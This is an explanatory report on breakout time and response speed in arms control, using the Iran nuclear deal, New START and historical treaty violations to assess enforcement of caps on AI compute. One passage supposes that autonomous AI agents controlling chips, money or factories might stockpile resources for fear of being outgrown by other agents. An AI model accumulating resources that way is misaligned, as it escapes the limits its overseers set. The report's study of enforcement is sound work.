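# Breakout time and response speed in enforcing resource caps on fast-acting AI agents

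## What is breakout time, and why does enforcing a cap depend on it?

Breakout time is how long a party to an arms agreement needs, once it starts cheating, to gain an advantage that the other parties can no longer undo. In nuclear diplomacy the term usually means, more narrowly, the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, and the negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal tried to keep that time at a year or more. Researchers who want limits on advanced AI now apply the same idea to agreements that would cap computer chips or the computation used to train an AI model. As in arms control, detecting a violation is useless if nobody can act on it before the violator gains its advantage.

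A resource cap is an agreed limit on what a party may hold or use. The party that exceeds it is the violator, and a party that keeps to it is a compliant party. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the other parties can no longer stop or reverse it, and breakout time runs from the start of the violation to that point. Detection time runs from the same start to a finding that the others accept, which may come well after the first suspicious satellite picture. Response time runs from that finding to the moment the response takes effect, and it includes the time spent deciding. The compliant parties can stop a violation only if

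detection time + response time < breakout time.

The response window, the time left to act after detection, is breakout time minus detection time. If it is negative, the violator breaks out before anyone agrees that there was a violation.

### Where the test comes from

American law on nuclear exports has contained a version of this test since 1978. Before the US government lets another country reprocess spent fuel of American origin, or receive the resulting plutonium, officials must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before that country could turn the material into a bomb. GAO's *B-219816* (1988), a legal opinion from the audit office of the US Congress, examines two such approvals, for Switzerland and Japan, and sets out how Leonard Weiss, a Senate staff director, calculated timely warning. Weiss started with conversion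 time, the time a country needs to make diverted material into an explosive device. He subtracted detection time to get warning time, and considered the warning timely if it exceeded reaction time, the time needed to fashion an effective diplomatic response. This is the inequality above under different names, except that Weiss ended detection time early if intelligence predicted a diversion before the inspectors found it.

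Everyone in that dispute agreed that conversion time was a technical matter and that reaction time depended on politics. They disagreed about whether political judgments, such as a country's good record on nonproliferation, could also count toward the warning. GAO concluded that the law allowed this, but that officials still had to assess how fast the country could build a bomb. Anyone who has to certify an AI agreement with a friendly government will likewise be tempted to substitute trust for an estimate of the party's speed, because trust is much easier to assert.

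The economist Li Gan carries the test over to AI. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries pause the development of more capable AI, and the follower then secretly resumes. The leader keeps its lead only if it detects the advance and restarts its own program before the follower catches up. (Gan also uses the term "response window", but subtracts the delay in restarting from the catch-up time, so that window still has detection time inside it.)

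### Effective verification

The best-known statement of the test comes from the Reagan administration. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, and senators wanted to know whether the Soviets could cheat. Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the talks began, told them the administration took "effective verification" to mean that if the other side exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee quoted his answer again in 2010 in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, on New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

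This standard tolerates some undetected cheating. In a December 1987 speech, preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze admitted that no available inspection scheme could guarantee that the Soviets had not hidden a missile. But they could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, and without testing, training and maintenance the missiles were of little military use. James Baker, as secretary of state, later said that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

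How much cheating is "significant" depends on what everyone already has. *FMCT Verification* (Ford 2009) pointed out that China had perhaps 200 to 300 nuclear weapons at the time, and that secretly amassing material for 30 more would not have upended the strategic balance. For a country with no weapons, material for one or two is serious, and in a fully disarmed world the first bomb would be significant almost immediately. A study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, drew on almost forty years of arms control and concluded that the only workable standard for a verification system is to detect militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response.

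This standard suits AI resources less well than missiles because some AI resources, unlike missiles, can multiply. A hidden factory whose robots can build more factories may be insignificant in the month it opens and decisive a year later, so the compliant parties have to judge a violation by how fast it can grow as well as by its size when they find it.

### What the test requires beyond detection

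Enforcing a cap also requires a response that works. When the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, the U.S. Senate committee noted, the United States could do little except publicize the evidence and prepare for possible attacks. Publicity hurt Soviet prestige, and the huge program was eventually dismantled or turned to acceptable work, but that is a slow remedy to rely on against a fast violator. Writing about a world without nuclear weapons, the nuclear policy scholars George Perkovich and James Acton called enforcement both harder and more important than verification (*Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, 2010).

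New START looked safe to the committee largely because the United States had a response ready. American missiles carried fewer warheads than they could hold, so the United States could add more if Russia cheated, and submarines at sea would survive however many warheads Russia added. The defense secretary judged that Russia could not achieve a militarily significant breakout. In this report's terms, the treaty passed the test mainly because breakout time was very long, and only partly because detection was quick. A cap on AI resources would need some equivalent of those spare warheads and submarines, but it is not obvious what that would be.

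The compliant party must also be willing to respond. If it answers a violation by restarting its own AI program, it brings back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. In Gan's model, restarting is worthwhile only if the strategic position it recovers outweighs the extra cost and the extra risk of catastrophe. Restarting is worthwhile in the main example. Gan also tests the much higher risks of the scenario on which the model draws, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a three-year pause that holds has a 2.3 percent chance. At those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible, however good the monitoring, at least until several months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

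A credible threat may prevent the violation, and deterrence is less demanding than reliable interception. In Gan's main example, a 32 percent chance of detection within the window is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a violator that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how confident we are that the violator will weigh its chances as the model assumes, and on how bad a successful breakout would be.

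### What a cap could limit, and whom it could bind

Most proposals for AI agreements limit computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. A limit can apply to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run (FLOP) or to the number of operations a group of chips can perform each second. Two of the eight would also cap chip production.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more detailed drafts. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone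 to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

How a party can break out depends on which of these limits it is under. A party that has agreed only to limit its training runs may lawfully own a very large number of chips and can break out by using them. A party under a cap on chips must first acquire more. Caps on factories or robots would apply earlier still, to the means of making chips and everything else, and would matter most if machines came to do most of the building.

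States are the natural parties to such agreements, and Scher and colleagues propose one led by the United States and China. But companies own much of the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Governments would have to impose the limits on those companies, or the companies would have to accept limits themselves. More speculatively, a cap might bind AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision, if they came to control chips, money or factories in their own right. An agent whose goals need few resources may still stockpile them because it fears that another agent will outgrow it and take what it has, and its stockpiling then gives the other agent the same fear. Among countries this is known as the security dilemma, and it would give agents the same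 reason to want a cap that all of them keep.

### A worked example

Suppose two parties start level, each holding the stock that the cap allows. One of them begins to cheat and doubles its stock every t months, while the other stays at the cap. After m months the violator holds 2^(m/t) times as much as its rival. If it wins once it holds k times as much, then

breakout time = t × log2(k),

where log2(k) is simply the number of doublings needed to grow k-fold. For k = 4 that is two doublings. The table shows the result for different doubling times, and what remains if detection takes three months.

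| Doubling time | Breakout time (k = 4) | Response window after 3 months' detection | Violator's stock at detection, relative to rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 9 months | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 2 months | none: detection comes 1 month too late | 8 times |
| 1 week | 2 weeks | none: detection comes about 11 weeks too late | about 8,000 times |

With a doubling time of six months, the violator is about 40 percent over the cap when the finding arrives, and the others have nine months to act. With monthly doubling, the same inspectors, working just as well, deliver their finding a month after the contest has ended. (The 8,000-fold figure is only arithmetic, since any real stock of chips or robots would run short of something long before reaching it.) To leave even one week for a response in the fastest case, the others would have to detect the violation and agree on it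 within a week.

Breakout time grows in proportion to the doubling time but only with the logarithm of the winning ratio, so a high ratio gives less protection than one might expect. Even if the violator needed a thousand times its rival's stock, it would get there in about ten doublings. At one doubling a week, that is ten weeks, so detection after three months would still be too late. A low ratio, however, leaves much less time to respond. If 1.5 times the rival's stock were enough to win, breakout with six-month doublings would take about three and a half months, and the nine-month window in the table would shrink to about two weeks.

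The violator's lead also depends on how the others respond. If they can switch off its excess stock, the lead disappears, but if they can only abandon the cap and start growing themselves, the lead stops widening and remains. For example, a violator that doubles its stock every six months will hold twice as much as its rival if detection takes three months and the response takes three more. If both sides then double at the same pace, the violator keeps that two-to-one lead indefinitely. Its rival can tolerate this if the decisive ratio is four to one, but has already lost if the ratio is two to one.

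The example assumes values for three things nobody knows: how fast growth would be, what ratio is decisive, and how fast the others would respond.

Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months, which is close to the top row of the table. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay on a proposed long pause in AI development, describes a secret project that reaches superintelligence within a week, which is nearer the bottom row. The two figures measure different things, because the project in the essay advances by improving its software and doesn't need more chips. A cap on hardware would also have to leave time to respond to that kind of breakout.

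The decisive ratio is even harder to estimate. Nuclear negotiators could start from a physical quantity, the material needed for one bomb, but AI has no equivalent. Gan's model of two equally capable countries can't determine how large a lead would be decisive, so Gan tries several values. The agreement is never supportable if a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is enough to win, but it lasts about a year if winning takes a lead worth twelve months.

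As for the response, Weiss's reaction time was the time for diplomacy, and the strategist Fred Iklé was already asking in 1961 what would follow detection. A group of governments that needed four months to turn an agreed finding into an effective response would pass the test in the top row of the table. It would fail in the other two rows even if inspectors caught the violation on the day it began.

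## How did the Iran nuclear deal keep breakout at a year, and what happened to that year?

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal chose a breakout time first and then looked for limits that would produce it. The US government told its team to extend the time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to a former US nuclear security official in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* In return for sanctions relief, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges, uranium stock and enrichment level. The US estimate of Iran's breakout time rose from two or three months to about twelve.

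### How enrichment works

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that fuels a nuclear explosion. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link a hundred or more in a cascade and pass the gas from one to the next. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the 3 to 5 percent that power reactors usually need or the roughly 90 percent that bombs need.

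Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and most of it comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 3.67 percent, the limit in the deal, removes about 113 of those 140 and leaves 27. Reaching 90 percent requires removing only 26 more. A country with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has therefore done most of the work for a bomb before it breaks any rule.

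### The arithmetic behind the twelve months

Breakout time is the work still to do divided by the work the centrifuges can do in a year:

breakout time (in years) = SWU still needed / (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year).

Most of Iran's centrifuges were first-generation IR-1s, each of which does about 1 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 of them, or about 5,060 SWU a year. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), estimated that making one bomb's material from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, which is just under twelve months of work at that rate (Heinonen, *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, 2015). The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* lists breakout times of 6.8 months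 for 9,000 centrifuges, 10 months for 6,104 and a year for 5,060. All three figures imply roughly 5,100 SWU, so they too seem to assume that Iran starts from natural uranium.

In 2015, however, Iran already had about 10,000 kilograms of enriched uranium. In *Coming Up Short*, the blogger strategicsimplicity calculates that about 1,000 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 percent is enough feed for the 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in one bomb, and that enriching it the rest of the way takes only about 1,000 SWU. The roughly 10,200 centrifuges Iran had enriching in July 2015 could have done that in little more than a month.

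The deal cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, measured in the form of a gas that is about two-thirds uranium by weight. That stock contains some 200 kilograms of uranium, a fifth of the feed for a bomb. Iran would need about 200 SWU to finish enriching that fifth and about 4,000 SWU to make the other four-fifths from natural uranium. The total is 4,200 SWU, or ten months' work for 5,060 centrifuges.

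Both results are a month or two shorter than the official figures. This rough arithmetic assumes that everything works immediately. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that real estimates also have to allow for the time to reconnect centrifuges for higher enrichment, for machines that break and for wasted material. Adding a month or two for these delays and losses would close both gaps, but that is a guess, since the official calculations are not public.

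The same sums show what each limit contributed. The table relaxes them one at a time, and then two together.

| What Iran has | SWU still needed | SWU per year | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the deal's limits: 5,060 IR-1s and 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 4,200 | 5,060 | 10 months |
| 10,200 IR-1s instead of 5,060 | 4,200 | 10,200 | 5 months |
| 5,060 newer IR-2m machines, at 4 SWU each | 4,200 | 20,240 | 2.5 months |
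| 1,500 kg of gas instead of 300 | 1,000 | 5,060 | 2.4 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 20% instead of 3.67% | 500 | 5,060 | 1.2 months |
| 10,200 IR-1s and 1,500 kg of gas | 1,000 | 10,200 | 1.2 months |

(The fifth row uses the Arms Control Association's figure that enriching to 20 percent is about 90 percent of the effort of reaching weapons grade.)

No single limit would have been enough. The official in Defense One compares the variables to sliders, since negotiators could have let Iran keep more uranium in exchange for giving up more centrifuges and still kept breakout time at a year. The limit on centrifuges was the weakest in the table, though it got much of the public attention. Doubling the number of centrifuges halves breakout time, while lifting the cap on the uranium stockpile cuts it by three-quarters.

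The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, an appendix to a guide that defends the deal, confirms the main figures. It lists 6,104 centrifuges installed and 5,060 enriching for ten years, and says these limits and the 300-kilogram cap on the uranium stock together put breakout at more than a year. It gives the stock's enrichment as 3.5 percent instead of 3.67, which hardly changes the result.

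The deal also made the limits slow to reverse. Iran had to remove its surplus centrifuges and the piping that connected them, and the IAEA kept both under seal. The deal addressed plutonium, the other route to a bomb, by requiring Iran to fill the core of an unfinished reactor with cement and redesign the reactor.

### Matching detection to the material

The IAEA, the UN agency that inspects nuclear sites, had for decades based its detection goals on how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates about a week for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and up to about three weeks for their pure compounds. The same materials inside spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, because the state would have to extract them first. Natural or low-enriched uranium would take three months to a year. The agency therefore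 aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium.

These detection goals leave almost no time for a response, which Leonard Weiss calculates as conversion time minus detection time. The goals may still deter a state that fears exposure, but they couldn't guarantee that anyone would be able to stop it. A one-year detection goal for low-enriched uranium was too slow for a country that could turn its stock into bomb material in two or three months.

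The Iran deal lengthened breakout time and shortened the time needed to detect a breakout. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the deal's formal name) describes daily inspector access to the declared enrichment sites, real-time monitoring of enrichment levels, and seals that signaled tampering directly to the agency. Inspectors would probably have detected a dash for a bomb at those sites within days or weeks, leaving about eleven months to respond.

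The deal also set a timetable for the response, described in *Parsing the Iran Deal* (Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues, 2015). A commission of the parties had 15 days to settle a complaint, and their foreign ministers could take 15 more. If the complaining party was still unsatisfied, it could notify the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This design was clever because a veto could bring the sanctions back but could not block them. On paper, the whole procedure took about 60 days. But sanctions do not themselves stop centrifuges, and critics complained that even twelve months gave governments too little time to act.

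### What breakout estimates leave out

The breakout estimate makes the danger look closer than it is, because it covers only the time needed to produce enough enriched uranium gas for one bomb. Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, assemble it with other parts and fit the result to a missile. The Arms Control Association's 2020 analysis cites former American officials who thought this would take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment that gave Iran six months to make the material but about two years to build a bomb. The analysis also argues that a government would be unlikely to accept the consequences of breaking out for a single untested weapon, and material for several would take longer to produce.

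Still, there is a good reason to measure breakout only up to the point where a country has enough material for a weapon. Inspectors can watch an enrichment plant, but work on the metal core needs much less space, and once the uranium has left the plant, outsiders may not know where to look for it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* adds that other governments will treat a country as a nuclear power once they think it can make the material. Building the weapon takes further months, but the compliant parties may not be able to use that time to respond.

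The twelve-month figure for declared sites also leaves out secret ones, which is a more serious omission. American intelligence agencies have judged since 2007 that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret facilities than inspected ones. A secret plant would probably be smaller and slower, but it would also take longer to find, so the twelve-month figure is little help in estimating how much time there would be to respond. The deal tried to make such a project harder by monitoring the whole supply chain, including uranium mines for 25 years and centrifuge production for 20, so that Iran would have had to duplicate nearly every step in secret.

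If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, Iran could contest their access for up to 24 days. Perkovich and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely, in most cases, that Iran could clean up traces of nuclear material in that time. But evidence of other weapons work, such as detonator tests, might disappear.

Breakout time also doesn't measure whether a country intends to build a bomb. Beasley and Mehvar (2024), in *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security*, treat it as a standard that the negotiators constructed and then used to tie the pace of Iran's program to the easing of sanctions. Someone did have to choose one bomb's worth of material as the line, but the rate at which 5,060 centrifuges enrich uranium is a physical fact that doesn't change when a government changes its mind. A limit on capacity is useful because intentions can shift. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani,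 an adviser to Iran's Supreme Leader, said that if he could return to his time as defense minister in the 1990s he would support building a bomb, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*

### The dispute over the expiry dates

Many of the limits were temporary, which became the main technical objection to the deal. Before the text was final, President Obama conceded that around years 13 to 15 "the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero."

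The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated how breakout time would shrink as the deal's limits loosened. It scaled from the official figure of twelve months for 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. After year eight, the deal let Iran build 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced models, the IR-6 and the IR-8. If they enriched 5 and 17 times as fast as an IR-1, each year's production would equal 4,400 IR-1s. Five years of production, added to the original machines, would equal about 27,000 IR-1s and cut breakout to roughly ten weeks in year 13. The caps on the uranium stock and the enrichment level would expire after year 15, and the Center calculated that breakout would take less than three weeks by the end of year 16. It put the danger point at about four weeks because the deal's dispute process took 30 days.

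The Arms Control Association, defending the deal, argued that Iran could switch on advanced machines in years 11 to 13 only if it removed IR-1s of equal total capacity, which would keep breakout time above twelve months through year 13. Breakout time would fall in years 14 and 15, but the 300-kilogram cap would still keep it above the two or three months it had been before the deal. The Association also doubted that the new machines would be ready, since centrifuges take years to perfect and Iran had not yet tested the IR-8 with uranium gas.

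Iran's enrichment plan, as described in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long Term Enrichment Plan* (2016), seems to support the defenders about year 13 and the critics about where things were heading soon afterward. It provided for only one production cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s in years 11 to 13, many fewer than the Center had assumed. But Iran would build up its cascades of two other advanced models during that time, and after year 13 it apparently faced no limit on them.

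The defenders also pointed out that inspections would continue after the limits expired, some of them indefinitely. But inspections can only shorten the time it takes to detect a violation. With a three-week breakout, detecting a violation on the first day would still leave too little time for the dispute process alone.

### How the year disappeared

The deal broke down well before the expiry dates. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran was keeping to the limits at the time, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still estimated Iran's breakout time at about twelve months.

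Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in May 2019, in small steps that it announced to the IAEA beforehand and promised to reverse if it got its sanctions relief. By June 2020 it was enriching uranium to 4.5 percent with more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones, and it held 1,088 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 percent. The Arms Control Association reported that estimates of Iran's breakout time had fallen to three to six months.

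Most of that fall in breakout time required no new technology. At about 4.7 SWU per kilogram, the 5,060 permitted centrifuges could enlarge the stock from 200 to 1,000 kilograms of uranium in about nine months. The cap on the stock was among the easiest limits to undo, though it had done much to create the one-year breakout time.

Iran went further from 2021, enriching some of its uranium to 20 and then 60 percent. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) put Iran's enrichment capacity at about 16,600 SWU a year, more than three times what the deal allowed. By early 2025 Iran could have made its first 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in less than a week, and enough for seven bombs in three weeks, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025).

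Breakout time became so short because of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The physicist Rob Goldston calculated that Iran had already done 99 percent of the work needed to bring all of it to weapons grade. The stock was big enough for about ten bombs, and finishing it would take only 564 SWU, or a little under 60 per bomb. A single cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges does 912 SWU a year, so it could finish one bomb's material in about three weeks. In 2015, producing one bomb's material would have taken ten months and 5,060 machines, which are much harder to hide than 175.

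On June 13, 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined it. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Inspectors also lost most of their view of the program, because Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA and has not let it back into the bombed facilities. UN sanctions returned later that year, and in October, ten years after the parties adopted the deal, Iran declared it over.

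War broke out again on February 28, 2026. In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that called for Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, but Russia and China opposed the move, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act. By late November talks had stalled over the uranium stock, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

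Nobody outside Iran can now reliably estimate its breakout time. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent is 440.9 kilograms, from the day the bombing began. The agency cannot establish the stock's current size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Most of the stock probably survived, and much of it may be in tunnels at Isfahan, but the cylinders are about the size of scuba tanks and easy to move, according to ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

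The number of working centrifuges is uncertain too. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first strikes, and inspectors had planned to visit it the morning the strikes began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

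### What failed politically and what failed in the timing

The deal guarded against an Iranian dash for a bomb, but its collapse began when the United States left while Iran was complying. No breakout calculation could have prevented that political decision. American sanctions, the strongest penalty available, were already back in force before Iran's first breach, so threatening them again could achieve little. Iran announced its breaches, which made detection almost immediate, and in 2019 the other parties still had most of a year to respond, so lack of time was not the obstacle.

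The timing design nevertheless had weaknesses that would have mattered under friendlier governments too. The designers expected a violator to rush to produce enough material for a bomb, but Iran exceeded the deal's limits gradually. None of its early steps was serious enough to justify a drastic response, yet each one reduced the time the other parties would have to respond if Iran did rush. A rule that treated a fall in breakout time to, say, nine months as a serious violation in itself would have suited this behavior better than a rule about individual limits, although the parties would have had to agree on how to calculate breakout time.

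Both halves of the response window also depended on Iran's cooperation, because Iran controlled the pace of enrichment and could withdraw much of the inspectors' access. In February 2021 the IAEA lost its ability to monitor centrifuge manufacturing. Breakout time was falling while the time needed to detect a secret plant was probably rising. Bombing could destroy centrifuges, but Iran's engineers kept what they had learned from building better ones, and the strikes made detection harder.

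We can't tell from the record whether a year would have been enough time to respond to a breakout. From the start of 2016 until May 2019, breakout time stayed at about twelve months and Iran did not try to break out. Breakout time then fell to less than a week, too short for any diplomatic response, and as far as anyone has established, Iran still did not try. The strikes of June 2025 came before Iran had a bomb because Iran had not used the time it had. The deal's designers had tried not to rely on such restraint.

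## How long do governments take to act once a violation is known?

The best-known arms violations of the past century went on for years after other governments learned of them. Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, explained why in his January 1961 article "After Detection—What?", before most of those violations happened. He complained that the arms control debate was mostly about how to detect violations. He argued that a government thinking of cheating would also ask how others would react if they caught it. If it expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" their reaction, even excellent inspectors would not deter it.

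### Iklé's argument

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) lists four things a violator might fear: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the balance, and measures that go further. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes how Iklé weighed them.

Iklé expected little from world opinion. Evidence moves the public only if it looks authoritative and impartial, and the public soon forgets. Sanctions worry a cautious violator more than a bold one, and the injured country may drop them to protect policies it cares about more. International organizations can help keep up the pressure, but a violator can exploit their weaknesses. Iklé therefore thought sanctions would fail without military measures behind them.

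The obvious military response to a violation is to restore the balance, for example by resuming the tests that a ban had stopped. If that is the only response, a violator gains if it escapes detection and, if caught, is no worse off than if there had been no agreement. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even." To deter cheating, the injured country must be visibly ready to do more than restore the balance, but the violator may bet that it won't, because doing more means spending more on defense and risking a faster arms race.

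Some simple arithmetic shows what hesitation costs. Suppose a violator gains G if nobody responds in time and suffers a penalty C if somebody does, which happens with probability p. Cheating is unattractive only if

pC > (1 − p)G, or C > G(1 − p)/p.

A response that only restores the balance sets the penalty, C, at zero, so it deters nobody unless a timely response is certain. If inspectors catch 95 percent of violations and governments always respond in time, a penalty of about 5 percent of the violator's gain is enough. If governments respond in time to only 30 percent of the violations that inspectors catch, the chance that a violation meets a timely response, p, falls to 0.285, and the penalty has to be two and a half times the gain. Restoring the balance is an even weaker deterrent when the violator's stock can multiply, because the violator keeps its lead.

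### Where the time goes

After the first evidence appears, governments have to confirm it, agree that it shows a violation, choose a response and carry it out. The first two steps are strictly part of detection time, which lasts until the other governments accept the finding. But the same governments carry out all four steps, and a delay at any step helps the violator equally.

The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, an essay written during the Iran deal negotiations, used a similar division to argue that a year would be too short. It predicted that governments that had just celebrated an agreement would not want to find a violation, and would at first ignore any signs of one until press reports forced them to pay attention.

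They would then argue about what the evidence meant, in what the essay called "interpretation wars." It gave two recent examples under the interim accord then in force. When a research institute reported that Iran had fed uranium gas into an advanced centrifuge, the United States told Iran to stop, and Iran replied that such tests were not a violation. When Iran illicitly bought parts for a reactor, American experts disagreed about whether it had broken the accord or only UN sanctions. Roberts noticed the same problem in 2001. Many American allies had come to distrust US evidence after the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Roberts added that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in punishing a violator.

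Governments take longer to choose a response when a violator moves in small steps. Iran gradually went from several hundred centrifuges to 19,000, avoiding a blatant violation that would provoke a harsh reaction. Governments that waited for a major violation before responding might never see one. Many governments may also not feel threatened by a violation. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Nonproliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's.

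The essay shows how a year could run out but doesn't establish that it would, because it doesn't estimate how long any stage would last. The final deal's dispute procedure, which could take about 65 days, addressed part of the objection. But the procedure began only when a government filed a complaint, and the deal set no deadline for filing one.

Even leaving an agreement can take months. The US-Soviet treaties on missile defenses and intermediate-range missiles both required six months' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a four-month notice period for an AI agreement would be at the 28th percentile among 86 existing agreements, so most require longer. A serious breach can justify suspending the treaty sooner, if the injured party is ready to say it has occurred.

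### Five slow responses

| Case | Violation began | Others found out | Public accusation | What followed | Time from discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Early 1920s | By 1926 | December 1926 | No effective response before war in September 1939 | Nearly 13 years |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Around 1980 | July 1983 | January 1984 | Construction stopped in October 1987 | 4 years |
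| North Korean plutonium | May 1992 | Late 1992 | Early 1993 | A deal froze production in October 1994 | 2 years |
| Iranian enrichment | By 1999 | August 2002 | August 2002 | UN sanctions in December 2006; an interim deal froze most of the program in January 2014 | 4 years to sanctions, 11 to the freeze |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Mid-2000s | 2008 | July 2014 | The United States left the treaty in August 2019; Russia kept the missile | 11 years |

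**Germany.** The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade an air force. During the 1920s Germany secretly trained pilots and tested weapons in the Soviet Union. The Manchester Guardian exposed the collaboration in December 1926, but the Allied inspectors left Germany the next month. In March 1935 Hitler announced an air force and conscription. The League of Nations condemned the move in April, and in June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 percent the size of the British one. Nobody doubted the evidence by then, but Britain and France were reluctant to bear the burden of responding, as Iklé would have predicted.

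**The Krasnoyarsk radar.** The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to very small missile defenses. A nationwide defense needs interceptor missiles, which a country can stockpile out of sight, and large radars to guide them, which take years to build and are hard to hide. By restricting the radars, the treaty forced a country planning a breakout to begin with the slowest and most visible part. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, where they could detect an incoming attack but would be poor at directing a defense of the interior and easy for an enemy to destroy.

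In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a ten-story radar that the Soviets had been building for several years near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far inland and facing across Soviet territory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, it was due to start working in 1987. The treaty's design had therefore worked, since the United States had about four years' warning.

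The Reagan administration spent those years arguing over how to respond. It reported the violation to Congress in January 1984 (Pike and Rich, 1984). It called the radar "almost certainly" a violation that year and a definite one only in February 1985, according to the newspaper article *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Pentagon wanted to commit offsetting violations, the arms control agency wanted old charges settled before any new agreement, and the State Department wanted clearer treaty language. Five years after the discovery, a Pentagon-led study of possible responses was still unfinished, according to *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, in the same newspaper.

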